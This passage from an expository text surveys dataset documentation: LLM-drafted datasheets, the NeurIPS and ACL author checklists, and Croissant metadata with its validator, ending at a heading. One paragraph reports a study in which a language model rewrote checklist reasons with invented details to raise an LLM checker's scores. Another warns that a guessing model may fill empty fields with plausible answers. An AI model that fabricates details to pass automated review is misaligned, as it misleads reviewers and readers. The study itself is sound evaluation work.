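Many of the practitioners Heger and colleagues interviewed wanted software to do as much of the documentation as possible. Language models can already do part of it, mainly by finding information in a paper and sorting it under the right headings.

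In *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets*, Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024) tested whether language models could document datasets using the text of 12 papers from two journals that publish descriptions of scientific data. For each topic, their program retrieved relevant passages from a paper and asked a model to answer using only those passages. The researchers then compared the answers with descriptions they had written. GPT-3.5 was right 81.21% of the time and Flan-UL2, an open model, 69.13%.

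The average obscured some serious weaknesses. GPT-3.5 named the authors and described the annotation teams correctly for all 12 papers, but it got the licence right for only one. The papers contained little about the dataset's licence but usually mentioned the article's own licence, which the model gave instead. It also sometimes gave the authors' workplace as the place where they had collected the data. Such mistakes are easy to miss because the answer looks plausible and appears in the paper. For example, a company might use the Swahili recordings commercially because the licence of the article describing them allowed it.

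These models are now old, and Arda and colleagues tested newer ones. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft all 30 Croissant fields for each paper, and 22 volunteers checked the drafts for 102 of the papers against the originals. The volunteers gave 9,595 ratings and judged the draft fully correct in 83.4% of them. This figure may be slightly high, since they saw the model's answer before looking for their own and might have been inclined to accept it.

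The researchers also compared 24 extraction systems. The best one gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the whole paper and asked it to fill in every field in a single request. Four more elaborate designs, which split the work into steps or among several model calls, did worse than a single request to the same model. All the systems had the most trouble with longer answers, such as those about collection and annotation, which combine details from different parts of a paper. Arda and colleagues describe current systems as "far from reliable" on these fields. The volunteers also disagreed about some of them, so part of the difficulty is deciding what a good answer would be.

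Other tools write descriptions in ordinary prose. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDDG*, generated descriptions of data tables and found that these made the tables easier to find with a search engine. Giving a model more information about a dataset can make its descriptions worse, according to *Less Is More? When Dataset Context Hurts LLM-Generated Dataset Descriptions* (2026). Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, used similar methods to reorganise existing model cards, which describe trained models, and to generate new ones for 48 models.

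Better models will probably make fewer mistakes, but they cannot extract information that a paper leaves out. In the 102 papers that the volunteers checked, 27.7% of the fields had no answer, so the correct response was to leave them empty. A model more prone to guessing might fill them with plausible answers, which would be worse than leaving gaps because users would have no reason to ask the creators for the missing information.

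Datasheets are also meant to do more than record accurate information. Gebru and colleagues wrote that creating one "is not intended to be automated", because they wanted creators to reflect on their choices and perhaps change them. Heger and colleagues concluded that the automation their participants wanted would conflict with this aim. Neither Giner-Miguelez and colleagues nor Arda and colleagues tested whether a draft makes authors think, since both judged the text by comparing it with a paper.

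A fluent model-written draft may tempt a busy author to approve it unread. But Heger's participants started with blank forms, and most of them did not reflect much either. Correcting a wrong answer could engage some people more than facing 51 questions. As a compromise, software could fill in facts it can read from the files, such as the number of recordings and their total length, while people answer the questions about purpose, consent and misuse. This would also avoid using models for many of the fields where they are least reliable.

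A draft based on a finished paper also comes too late to change how the team made its dataset. If the annotators' home cities are missing from the draft, the Swahili team can still warn users about the Mombasa transcripts, but by then it cannot recruit more annotators from Mombasa.

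## Checklists that authors sign at submission

A checklist is a fixed list of questions that authors answer about their paper when they submit it. It is much shorter than a datasheet and covers a paper rather than a dataset, so a conference can require one from everyone, including researchers who only use other people's data, and can reject papers submitted without one.

Authors answer each question "yes", "no" or "not applicable", usually with a short reason. They name the section of the paper that contains the information if the answer is "yes", and explain why it is missing if the answer is "no". Reviewers see the answers along with the paper. Organisers hope that authors will notice gaps while they can still fill them, and that reviewers will have fewer questions later.

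### The data questions

NeurIPS includes a 16-question checklist in its 2026 paper template. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the ACL's conferences, has authors complete the Responsible NLP checklist in its submission form. That checklist has 18 questions in five groups, and authors need not give reasons for a group that does not apply, such as the one on human annotators. The table shows what authors should report about data under each checklist, with question numbers.

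| Subject | NeurIPS | Responsible NLP |
|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | Credit to the creators, and the licence (12) | Credit (B1), licence (B2), and whether the use fits the intended one (B3) |
| New datasets | Documentation supplied with the data (13) | Documentation of matters such as languages and demographic groups (B5) |
| Access and size | Open access to data and code (5) | Number of examples, and how many are for training and testing (B6) |
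| Risky content | Safeguards for data with a high risk of misuse (11) | Checks for personal details and offensive content (B4) |
| Annotators and participants | Instructions and pay (14) | Instructions (D1), recruitment and pay (D2), demographics and location (D5) |
| Consent and ethics | Risks to participants, and approval by an ethics board (15) | Consent (D3) and approval by an ethics board (D4) |

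Both venues add notes on what a good answer involves. NeurIPS asks authors to name the version and licence of each existing dataset and give the terms of service of any website they scraped. For new datasets, it asks them to use a structured template and discuss consent. ACL Rolling Review links to datasheets, data statements and Hugging Face's dataset cards, and expects authors to report the number of examples even for a well-known benchmark.

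The NeurIPS rules on pay are not entirely consistent. The checklist notes refer to the minimum wage "in the country of the data collector", while the code of ethics refers to the region where the work takes place. The two amounts could be very different if a Canadian university hired annotators in Mombasa.

The careless Swahili team could answer "yes" to the NeurIPS question on new datasets, because "well documented" is a matter of opinion. A "yes" to question B5 would be harder to justify, because the team never noted where its speakers lived. If it answered "no" and gave that reason, readers would at least know that nobody could check how well the recordings covered the coast. Neither checklist asks about annotator training, errors in the labels or who will maintain the data.

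### The proposal behind the Responsible NLP checklist

Many of the ACL's data questions come from *Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?* (2021), by Rogers, Baldwin and Leins. They argued that the principles of good data use often conflict. For example, other researchers need the data to reproduce an experiment, but sharing it may violate someone's privacy. Twitter allowed researchers to distribute only the ID numbers of tweets. This rule gave users more control over their posts, but it made anonymisation impossible, and researchers could not rebuild the full dataset once some tweets had disappeared. Laws on copyright and privacy also differ between countries.

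Rogers and colleagues did not try to settle what counts as fair pay or sensitive data. They wanted authors to give their reasons in a standard form, so that the field could compare them and gradually agree on norms. Their checklist had two items for authors who reuse a dataset and five for those who release a new one:

- the legal basis for using and distributing the data
- the full procedure for collecting it, including efforts to pay people fairly
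- the conditions for using it safely
- the conditions for reusing it safely
- approval by an ethics board, or a reason why none was necessary

The item on reuse was partly a response to a loophole. Researchers sometimes get access to data because their work is non-commercial, then release the data, or a model trained on it, under a licence that permits commercial use.

Rogers and colleagues argued that checklists are needed even though universities already have ethics boards. Boards mainly review plans, while people who want to reuse a dataset need the information after publication. Boards also follow different rules in different countries, and those in the United States are discouraged from considering the long-term effects of research. According to a study that Rogers and colleagues cite, researchers had sought a board's approval for fewer than 0.8% of NLP papers published since 2006.

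The proposed checklist was voluntary, and authors would publish it with their paper. The organisers of the NAACL 2022 conference combined it with the NeurIPS 2021 checklist and an older reproducibility checklist, as they explain in *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*. ACL Rolling Review adopted the combined checklist in December 2021 and described it in its notice *Arr Changes December* as "intended to inform and educate".

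ACL adopted only part of the proposal. Rogers and colleagues wanted a separate checklist for each dataset, but ACL authors complete one for the whole paper. The legal basis is now mentioned only in a note under the question on licences. Authors also no longer have to explain why they chose an existing dataset over the alternatives. That requirement might have led some of them to reconsider using the same few benchmarks as everyone else.

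### What is compulsory

NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review require authors to complete a checklist, but not to have followed the practices it covers. NeurIPS desk-rejects papers without a checklist. ACL Rolling Review desk-rejects papers whose authors systematically fail to answer relevant questions by either pointing to a section of the paper or giving a reason. An honest "no" is generally safe at both venues if the authors justify it. Both list being unable to find a dataset's licence as an example of an acceptable reason.

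Incorrect or misleading answers can also lead to desk rejection at ACL Rolling Review, according to *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). The NeurIPS template sets no specific penalty for them. Both venues now publish the completed checklists of accepted papers. ACL 2023 was an early ACL conference to do so, and publication became a requirement with EMNLP 2025.

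NeurIPS's instructions to reviewers about the checklist are somewhat inconsistent. According to the template, the conference will ask reviewers to treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but the handbook and the dataset track's guidelines invite them to "feel free to use" it. The review form has no field for it.

### "Yes" answers and acceptance

The largest study of checklists and acceptance is *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), by Magnusson, Smith and Dodge. It covers the older reproducibility checklist, which was mostly about experiments but had six items on data. The researchers obtained anonymous checklist answers and acceptance decisions for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021.

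Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. Magnusson and colleagues grouped submissions by their number of "yes" answers, which accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance rates between groups (r² = 0.53). The 664 papers with "yes" for every item were an exception. At each conference, their acceptance rate was between 3 and 10 percentage points below average. The researchers suspect that some of these authors ticked everything to get through the form. They also take the result as a sign that reviewers judged the papers themselves rather than the checklist answers.

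A correlation between "yes" answers and acceptance doesn't show that the checklist improved papers. Suppose 500 papers come from experienced teams, who answer "yes" to 16 items and have half their papers accepted. Another 500 come from newcomers, who answer "yes" to ten items and have 30% accepted. Papers with more "yes" answers would be accepted more often even if nobody changed a word because of the checklist. The type of paper matters too, since a paper with few experiments will have more N/A answers and may also appeal to reviewers more or less. Conversely, if a checklist worked so well that every author could truthfully answer "yes" to every item, the answers would not correlate with acceptance.

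A comparison over time is more relevant, though still weak. For eight of ten items, authors whose papers were accepted reported the information more often than it appeared in 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. But researchers checked the 2018 papers themselves, whereas the later figures rely on authors' own answers, which can be too generous. Magnusson and colleagues point to NeurIPS 2019, where authors said that code was available for 38.8% of submissions, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had to confirm it. To isolate the effect of a checklist, a venue could give it to a random half of authors, then have people who don't know which authors received it read the papers.

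About 44% of submissions in the study involved new data, and their acceptance rate was 5.1 percentage points lower than the rest. Even submissions whose authors said they had fully described their data collection were accepted less often than average. Reviewers also rated papers with new data as slightly harder to reproduce. Those ratings may be partly accurate, since collecting a dataset again is difficult, but Magnusson and colleagues also suspect that reviewers value data work less.

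Nearly one in 11 submissions with new data neither shared it nor described how the authors had collected it. The conferences still accepted 28.9% of these, compared with 39.4% of all submissions. A single checklist item covered all of data collection, so the researchers recommended separate questions on each practice. The Responsible NLP checklist has since done this in part.

### A language model that checks the answers

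Reviewers have little time to check checklists, so software might do it for them. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this at NeurIPS 2024 that showed results only to the submitting authors, who could upload a draft before the deadline. For each of the 15 questions then on the checklist, GPT-4 received the paper and the authors' answer and reason. It returned written comments and a verdict of either "no significant concerns" or "needs improvement".

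Authors made 234 submissions, covering 184 different papers. Every submission received "needs improvement" on at least eight questions, and more than half received it on 12 or more. Authors could learn little from the verdicts alone, since even a carefully prepared paper would fail most of the questions. The comments were more specific, usually with four to six points per question.

Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant, about 70% found it useful and 70% planned to make changes. The share who had expected it to be useful was about 20 percentage points higher. Of 52 written comments on problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned that the assistant was too strict. In one case, it inferred from a discussion of "interpretability" that the research involved human subjects. These authors had volunteered for the trial and then chosen to answer the second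 survey, so others might have been less satisfied.

Many of the changes were to the checklist rather than the paper. Of the 35 authors who described what they would do, 14 said they would improve the reasons in their checklist, and only six said they would add details about experiments, datasets or computing. In 40 cases, authors uploaded the same paper twice, and more than half of the reasons they rewrote at least doubled in length. The most common change of answer, made by five authors, was from N/A to "yes" on the documentation of new datasets and other assets. These authors may have added documentation or just realised that the question applied to them. The trial had no comparison group, and Goldberg and colleagues do not claim that the assistant caused the changes.

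The researchers also tested whether authors could deceive the assistant if a conference used it to judge papers. They had a second language model rewrite the reasons without changing the papers. After three rounds, average scores had risen on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new reasons contained invented details, which the assistant accepted.

GPT-4 is now well behind the best models, and a newer one would probably catch more claims that contradict the paper. But many answers about data concern events outside the paper. If the Swahili team writes that every speaker signed a form, a model that reads only the paper can't check whether they did. The automated report that NeurIPS now gives dataset-track reviewers relies on a metadata file, which the authors also supply.

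### Asking for the information itself

An author can answer "yes, section 3" without thinking much about what section 3 contains. The *REFORMS* checklist (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is more demanding because most of its 32 items require a fact or a justification instead of a tick. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on the items. The checklist is for studies that use machine learning to support a scientific claim, such as how predictable people's lives are. It isn't designed for a typical NeurIPS paper, which proposes a better method, though the researchers think parts of it could still help.

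Three of the eight modules deal with data. Authors identify the exact dataset with a link or permanent identifier. They state where and when they got the data, how annotators labelled it, how large the sample is and what percentage is missing. They list any examples they excluded, with reasons, and every change made to the raw data before the model used it, ideally in a flow chart.

The most probing item links the data to the paper's conclusion. Authors first state which population their claim is about, and later explain why their data represents it. Suppose a linguist uses a model to detect English words in the Swahili recordings and claims that people in Mombasa switch to English less often than people in Nairobi. She would have to report that her team rejected a third of the Mombasa recordings, mostly because of market noise. A referee could then ask whether traders, who deal with tourists,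 switch more often than the people who remained in the sample.

Kapoor and colleagues leave consent, pay and licences out of these modules, and intend REFORMS to supplement ethics review. Journals can require the checklist, and referees can ask for it when they have concerns about a paper. Authors can still fill it in badly, but a vague justification is easier to spot than a wrongly ticked box.

### The box-ticking objection

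Critics worry that authors will give whatever answers get their paper accepted, without changing how they work. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) provides the best evidence, analysing the published checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025. In the main track, authors gave 2,074 "no" answers that required a reason. About 45% of the reasons were ten words or shorter, including 213 that were blank.

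Carelessness was also common. Of the 1,809 main-track checklists, 281 (15.5%) contained a contradiction. In 171 of these, the authors said they had not used or created any data, code or models, then answered "yes" to a question about them. Some authors cited the same few sections for many questions, which would make their answers tedious to verify.

These figures show that many authors rushed the form, but not that they neglected their data. A short reason can be adequate. Jinnath and Zhao give "The artifacts are used with their original license" as an example of an explanation, and at eight words it would count as brief. More importantly, they did not check whether the "yes" answers were true. Their data also covers only accepted papers, so it cannot show whether reviewers penalized bad answers.

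Jinnath and Zhao recommend that the form reject blank reasons and contradictory answers, which would be easy and sensible. Their suggested minimum word count is less promising, because in the NeurIPS trial a language model easily produced fuller reasons for papers that had not changed.

The harder problem is that a team can admit it never asked speakers for consent and still satisfy the checklist, because venues deliberately made "no" a safe answer. If "no" led to rejection, authors with something to hide would answer "yes", and only honest authors would be penalized. NeurIPS does warn authors that reviewers will not look kindly on a "no" about whether a paper's claims match its results or whether others can reproduce its experiments, but it gives no such warning for the six data questions. The general instructions even permit N/A when information is "Not Available", though the notes under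 those six questions give N/A narrower meanings.

A checklist therefore has to be backed by other rules and by reviewers. A separate rule can make a practice compulsory, as the code of ethics does for minimum pay, and the checklist then gives reviewers a place to look for breaches. Reviewers can also follow up on a "no". If the Swahili team admits that it did not record where its speakers lived, a reviewer can ask it during the rebuttal to narrow its claims. The ACL advises its ethics reviewers to begin with the authors' checklist, but says it is "sorely lacking in enough manpower" for all the reviewing it would like to do.

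Publishing the answers helps readers spot false ones, though usually after the conference has accepted the paper. A venue could instead check a few "yes" answers in a random sample of submissions. This would take minutes per paper and give authors a reason to answer accurately, since they could not predict which papers would be checked.

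## Metadata files that software can check

Authors write datasheets and checklist answers for human readers, so a person has to check even simple things, such as whether a dataset has a licence. Croissant, the format NeurIPS requires for new datasets, puts such information in fixed places where a program can find it. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released the first version in March 2024.

The Croissant format extends schema.org, a vocabulary that websites already use to describe their pages to search engines (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, *Croissant*, 2024). A Croissant file accompanies a dataset without altering it, so people can also write one for an old dataset. Google's search engine for datasets can show only datasets that have a Croissant file.

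### The parts of a Croissant file

A Croissant file is written in JSON, a common text notation that pairs names with values. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) defines version 1.1 of the format, in which one entry describes the dataset as a whole. File objects describe single files, and file sets describe groups of similar files. A record set describes how the contents form records, such as the rows of a table, and fields are the pieces of information in each record.

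Suppose the Swahili team has packed its recordings into one archive, along with a table of transcripts. Part of the Croissant file could look like this:

```json
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "name": "swahili-dictation",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "inLanguage": "sw",
  "distribution": [
    { "@type": "cr:FileObject", "@id": "swahili.zip",
      "contentUrl": "data/swahili.zip",
      "encodingFormat": "application/zip",
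      "sha256": "9f2c41d07be85a36c1e4f8072d9ab3560e7714cd58fa2b93a6d01e8c47b5f239" },
    { "@type": "cr:FileObject", "@id": "transcripts",
      "contentUrl": "transcripts.csv",
      "containedIn": { "@id": "swahili.zip" },
      "encodingFormat": "text/csv" },
    { "@type": "cr:FileSet", "@id": "audio",
      "containedIn": { "@id": "swahili.zip" },
      "encodingFormat": "audio/wav",
      "includes": "*.wav" }
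  ],
  "recordSet": [
    { "@type": "cr:RecordSet", "@id": "clips",
      "field": [
        { "@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "clips/transcript",
          "dataType": "sc:Text",
          "source": { "fileObject": { "@id": "transcripts" },
                      "extract": { "column": "transcript" } } },
        { "@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "clips/city",
          "dataType": "sc:Text",
          "source": { "fileObject": { "@id": "transcripts" },
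                      "extract": { "column": "city" } } }
      ] }
  ]
}
```

For brevity, the extract omits several entries that MLCommons requires: the vocabularies and the version of Croissant, the licence, the dataset's web page, a description, the creators and the publication date. The NeurIPS hosting guidelines list slightly different core fields, which include record sets but not the description, creators or publication date.

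The `@type` line at the top identifies the file as a description of a dataset, so a search engine can list the dataset under its `name`. Someone looking for Swahili data can find it through `inLanguage`, since "sw" is the standard code for the language. A program can read `version` to identify which release a paper used.

The files come under `distribution`. Each has an `@id`, a label that other parts of the description can use to refer to it. For the archive, `contentUrl` and `encodingFormat` give the location and format, so a program can download and unpack the data. The `sha256` line is a checksum, a string of characters calculated from the file's contents. If the team replaced even one recording, the new archive would have a different checksum, and a program could warn users that their copy did not match the description. Checksums would have made it obvious that the circulating versions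 of Iris were different. In the second file object, `containedIn` indicates that the table of transcripts is inside the archive. The file set covers all the recordings with one pattern, `*.wav`, so the team doesn't have to list 5,000 files.

Each field under `recordSet` has a `dataType`, which is text here, and a `source`, which is a column in the table. The program can therefore load 5,000 records, each with a transcript and a city, without code written specifically for this dataset. It could also count the recordings from each city.

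A full file would have another field linking each transcript to its audio. MLCommons lists common data types for images and video but none for audio, though authors can use the audio type from schema.org. Croissant can also mark which records are for training and which are for testing. If the team marked its 500 test recordings, a training program could leave them out automatically.

### The responsible AI fields

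A user could not learn from these entries that the Mombasa transcripts have more errors. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) adds 20 fields for such information, drawing on earlier templates such as data cards and nutrition labels. Nineteen take free text, and one takes dates.

An early draft of the NeurIPS 2026 guidelines listed all 20 metadata fields for authors to fill in where relevant. The final version requires eight, a minimal set that the chairs of the Evaluations and Datasets Track and the Croissant RAI team agreed on (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*).

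| Field | What authors should provide | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Gaps in coverage, quality problems, and uses they advise against | Text |
| Biases | Groups or situations with too many or too few examples, and the likely effect on models | Text |
| Personal or sensitive information | The kinds present, such as age, language, health or religion | Text |
| Use cases | What the data should measure, evidence that it does, and uses that nobody has validated | Text |
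| Social impact | Possible benefits and harms, including misuse, and steps to reduce the harms | Text |
| Synthetic data | Whether the dataset contains any artificially generated data | Yes or no |
| Source datasets | Existing datasets from which this one derives | Web addresses |
| Provenance activities | How people or programs collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and who or what they were | Structured entries with text |

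The Swahili team might fill in two of the fields like this:

```json
{
  "rai:dataBiases": "Nairobi accounts for 3,600 of the 5,000 recordings, and nine of the 12 annotators grew up there. Transcripts from Mombasa have more errors (15 words in a hundred) than those from Nairobi (6). Models trained on this data will probably make more mistakes with coastal speech.",
  "rai:personalSensitiveInformation": "The data includes voices, language and city. Some speakers mention their health or religion. We store names separately, but people who know a speaker could recognise the voice. All speakers signed a consent form that allows public release."
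}
```

NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for adding these fields, asks for this level of detail. It advises authors to describe the actual distribution of the data instead of writing that the data "may contain demographic bias". It also asks what authors did to protect personal information and what privacy risk remains.

In the original specification, the use cases field was mainly a list of uses, such as training or testing. NeurIPS now also asks for evidence that the data measures what it should, which might include human baselines or expert checks of the labels. The Swahili team would need to show that a program's score on the 500 test recordings is a good indication of how well it takes dictation.

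Some of the original 20 fields, including the plan for maintaining the data, have no equivalent among the eight. Authors can still add a maintenance plan, but NeurIPS does not require it.

These fields also seem harder to fill in consistently. Akhtar and colleagues asked nine volunteers to describe ten widely used datasets, with three people assigned to each. They agreed more often on the core fields than on the RAI fields. All nine came from the community that was developing Croissant, so ordinary authors might well agree less.

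### What software can fill in

Authors seldom need to write the core fields by hand, because Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Harvard Dataverse generate them when someone uploads a dataset. According to Akhtar and colleagues, Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML were able to add Croissant with little effort because it builds on schema.org and does not require them to rearrange their data. By 2024 these three platforms described over 400,000 datasets in Croissant. The ODI, a British institute that promotes open data, has since worked on similar support for CKAN, the software behind many public data portals.

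A platform can calculate a file's checksum, read the names of its columns, and copy the title and licence that the uploader entered. But it can't work out from the Swahili recordings why the team rejected 1,200 others or what the team paid the annotators. It could copy a discussion of biases from the dataset's card, but Yang and colleagues found that even the cards of popular datasets contain little on the subject. The platforms therefore leave the RAI fields to authors.

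The core fields that platforms generate can also be incomplete or wrong. *Assessment of metadata descriptors of AI-ready datasets*, by Bolleman, Castro and colleagues, examined files from Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML in November 2024 and found that some lacked mandatory entries. The results are preliminary and do not give the number of files affected. For *Croissant Baker*, Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026) uploaded seven datasets to Hugging Face and Kaggle. Hugging Face generated no record sets for five of them. In a set of intensive care records, Kaggle labelled four columns as dates, though they contained minutes since a patient's admission, so a program that relied on the labels would misread them.

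Hospitals and companies that cannot upload their data to a public platform can generate a Croissant file on their own computers with Croissant Baker, a free tool developed by Al Attrach and colleagues. The tool finds every file in a folder and calculates its size and checksum. It then uses a separate module for each format to extract information such as column names and data types, combines the results, and checks that they form valid Croissant. The user has to supply the description, creators, licence and any RAI text, which the tool copies into the file. Croissant Baker took 13 seconds on a laptop to process almost 10 GB of hospital records, whereas writing a Croissant file by hand takes an estimated 15 to 30 minutes.

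The researchers tested the tool on 25 datasets from papers that NeurIPS accepted for its 2025 dataset track. It produced a valid file for 24 of them and stopped with an error message on the other, which was in a format it did not support. They then compared its output with the Croissant files that authors had submitted. The data types agreed for 97.9% of the 235 fields that appeared in both.

This figure excludes fields that appeared in only one of the two files. All 25 datasets were also on Hugging Face, so software had probably generated many of the submitted files too. A second test is more convincing. Open Targets, a drug research resource, had published its own metadata for 55 datasets. Croissant Baker found all 819 columns and gave 798 (97.4%) the same type as Open Targets had. The other 21 contained whole numbers that Open Targets had labelled as decimals, so the tool was arguably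 right about those too.

Both tests concern the structure of the data, which such a tool can infer. The tool guesses some data types from a sample of rows, so a person still needs to check unusual columns. It also has no module for ordinary audio files, so it would describe the Swahili transcripts but skip the recordings. Al Attrach and colleagues recommend datasheets or data cards to document how people collected the data. They also suggest that a language model could propose some of the missing text for a person to review. That person would need to check longer RAI answers with particular care, since models did worst on these in the tests by Arda and colleagues.

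### What the validator can establish

Authors can test their file before submission with the NeurIPS validator, an online tool that runs four checks in order. Reviewers receive the same information, and Vanschoren and colleagues warn that missing RAI metadata will be flagged during review.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What could still be wrong with the Swahili dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The file is valid JSON | A program can read it | Any of the content |
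| It follows the Croissant schema | The required core entries, such as the licence, are there in the right form | The licence allows commercial use, but the speakers agreed only to research |
| The required RAI fields are present | The authors have addressed each field in the file | The biases field mentions a shortage of older speakers but not the errors in the Mombasa transcripts |
| Records load in a reasonable time | The data is where the file indicates, and a program can open it | The transcripts are inaccurate |

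In an earlier version of the validator, the last check loaded only one record from each record set, so it could have missed a fault in the other 4,999 Swahili recordings. The validator allowed ten minutes for loading and treated a failure as a warning, which is reasonable because some datasets can't be loaded automatically.

These checks of form are still useful. Al Attrach and colleagues deliberately removed a file from one dataset, renamed part of another and changed a column name, and Croissant's standard software library detected every change. The careless Swahili team would have had to choose a licence and provide a working link. But it could have passed the third check by writing "None known" under biases, perhaps sincerely.

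Authors can also satisfy the requirement without putting much in the file. NeurIPS lets them refer to a section of the paper when Croissant cannot fully express the information, for example because it includes equations. An entry such as "See Appendix C" is enough for a reviewer who has the paper, but a program searching for datasets with few coastal speakers could not use it.

Software could check more claims if authors supplied more structured information. In version 1.1, MLCommons shows how to attach details about the annotator to each label. If the Swahili table included each annotator's home city, a program could count the Mombasa recordings transcribed by people from Nairobi, and a reviewer could compare the result with the biases field. Authors can also use standard codes for conditions such as "non-commercial use only". A program could flag a dataset whose licence is more permissive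 than those of its sources, if its developers had programmed it to interpret the codes.

This extra detail creates a privacy risk, because with only 12 annotators, a home city, age and gender could be enough to identify someone. Even with the detail, a program can only compare the authors' statements with each other and with the files. A reviewer would need a blank copy of the consent form to compare the licence with what the speakers agreed to. The form would take a minute or two to read, but none of the eight fields includes it.

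## How NeurIPS made dataset requirements compulsory, 2021 to 2026

The NeurIPS validator is the latest of several measures tightening the conference's rules on data. In 2021, authors in the new dataset track could document their data in almost any form. By 2026, the organisers were desk-rejecting papers without a valid Croissant file. Because the changes came in stages, it is possible to compare how authors responded to recommendations with how they responded to requirements.

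### Written rules, 2021 to 2023

Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) gave the reasons for the track in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*. Most people at NeurIPS designed algorithms and often struggled to find good data for testing them, so many used whatever was convenient, including toy problems and biased datasets. Reviewers in the main track concentrated on algorithms, so the new track had its own criteria. The new track also let reviewers see authors' names because, NeurIPS explained, anonymity is often impossible once a dataset is online.

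The track received 484 papers in its first year and accepted 174 (36%), as Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*. Authors who introduced a dataset had to meet a list of requirements in their supplementary material, and some published the list with their answers. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark for finding unexpected objects in images, did so in an appendix. Its creators had to supply documentation and intended uses, links to the data and its metadata, and a plan for hosting, licensing and maintenance. They wrote a complete datasheet and gave both parts of the data a DOI.

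The 2022 list of requirements includes an explicit licence and mentions DOIs. It appears in *Dungeons and Data* (2022), a paper on a dataset from the computer game NetHack. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) also dates the strict licence requirement to 2022.

The NeurIPS (2023) call for papers required authors to accept all responsibility if their data violated anyone's rights, and to explain how the data would remain available for a long time. They also had to add structured metadata to the dataset's web page, using a standard such as schema.org, and to mention any language model that played an important part in their method, for instance in filtering the data. NeurIPS "highly recommended" a permanent identifier. In 2025, it began requiring a single metadata format that software could check. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* describes structured metadata itself as a new requirement that year, but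 it was already required in 2023.

In 2023, authors could still host their data anywhere and, in special cases, release it up to a year after the submission deadline. They could also choose their own form of documentation, though NeurIPS recommended datasheets and similar templates. The published call's criterion on structured templates had the placeholder "TODO" where an example should have been. Reviewers were supposed to consider whether the documentation was complete, but had no common format to judge it against.

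### The track's early datasets

*A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) examines how authors managed their data under these rules. It covers all the track's dataset papers from 2021 (73) and 2022 (85), and a random sample of 80 of the 193 from 2023. Two of the researchers developed the categories on 30 papers, then labelled the rest separately and compared their labels regularly.

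Provenance was often hard to trace. In 136 of the 238 papers (57%), the authors built their dataset at least partly from existing data. Many wrote only that they had "collected" or "exported" it, so a reader could not tell whether they had downloaded a finished dataset or scraped web pages and cleaned up the results. Authors who gathered data themselves, as the Swahili team did, generally described the process well. Most papers with human annotators stated who the annotators were, but 13 of the 41 that used crowdworkers did not name the hiring platform, so nobody can look into the working conditions there.

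Authors distributed their data in many different ways:

| Where the authors put the data | Papers (of 238) |
|---|---|
| Personal or lab website | 44 |
| Zenodo | 34 |
| GitHub | 33 |
| Google Drive | 32 |
| Hugging Face | 20 |
| University or similar institutional storage | 13 |
| Kaggle | 8 |

Zenodo issues DOIs and keeps a record of versions, whereas personal websites and cloud drives generally do neither. Wu and colleagues could still access almost all the datasets, 20 of which required manual approval from their creators. But some links were dead, and several papers gave no link, so they had to use a search engine.

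Authors discussed ethics, possible harms or broader effects in only 96 papers (40%). When they discussed privacy, they mostly described removing personal information, such as faces and car number plates, and said little about what they owed the people in the data. Some were frank about the limits of their samples. One team, for example, had recruited college students for convenience and warned of possible bias in age, race and income.

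The researchers checked the papers, their supplementary material and the hosting sites, and found no licence for 36 datasets, though their table of licences gives the number as 30. Even the lower figure is about one in eight. Licences were usually in an appendix, and some authors had put their own licence on other people's material. MineDojo, for example, applied new licences to a collection that included YouTube videos and text from Reddit and a wiki, each of which had its own terms.

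NeurIPS required an explicit licence from 2022 at the latest, so some of these papers probably broke a rule without anyone stopping them. Authors also often ignored recommendations. Wu and colleagues found a datasheet in 48% of papers from 2021, 62% from 2022 and 53% from 2023. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because they did not count datasheets posted elsewhere, but there is no sign of a steady rise.

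The track still did better than some venues with a much longer history of publishing data. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 of its papers from the same three years with papers from data journals, which publish descriptions of scientific datasets:

| Share of papers that covered | Data journals | NeurIPS dataset track |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how far the data generalises | 8% | 65% |
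| Social concerns | 12% | 58% |
| For language data, the setting of the speech | 17% | 72% |
| For annotated data, the tools or platform used | 74% | 96% |

NeurIPS asked its authors about intended and responsible use, which may explain part of the difference, but the two groups also wrote for different readers. A biologist who publishes soil measurements may see no reason to discuss social concerns, while someone who publishes photographs of pedestrians has an obvious one. The 58% figure is also well above the 40% that Wu and colleagues found for ethics, so the result depends a good deal on what researchers count as covering a subject.

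### Croissant becomes compulsory

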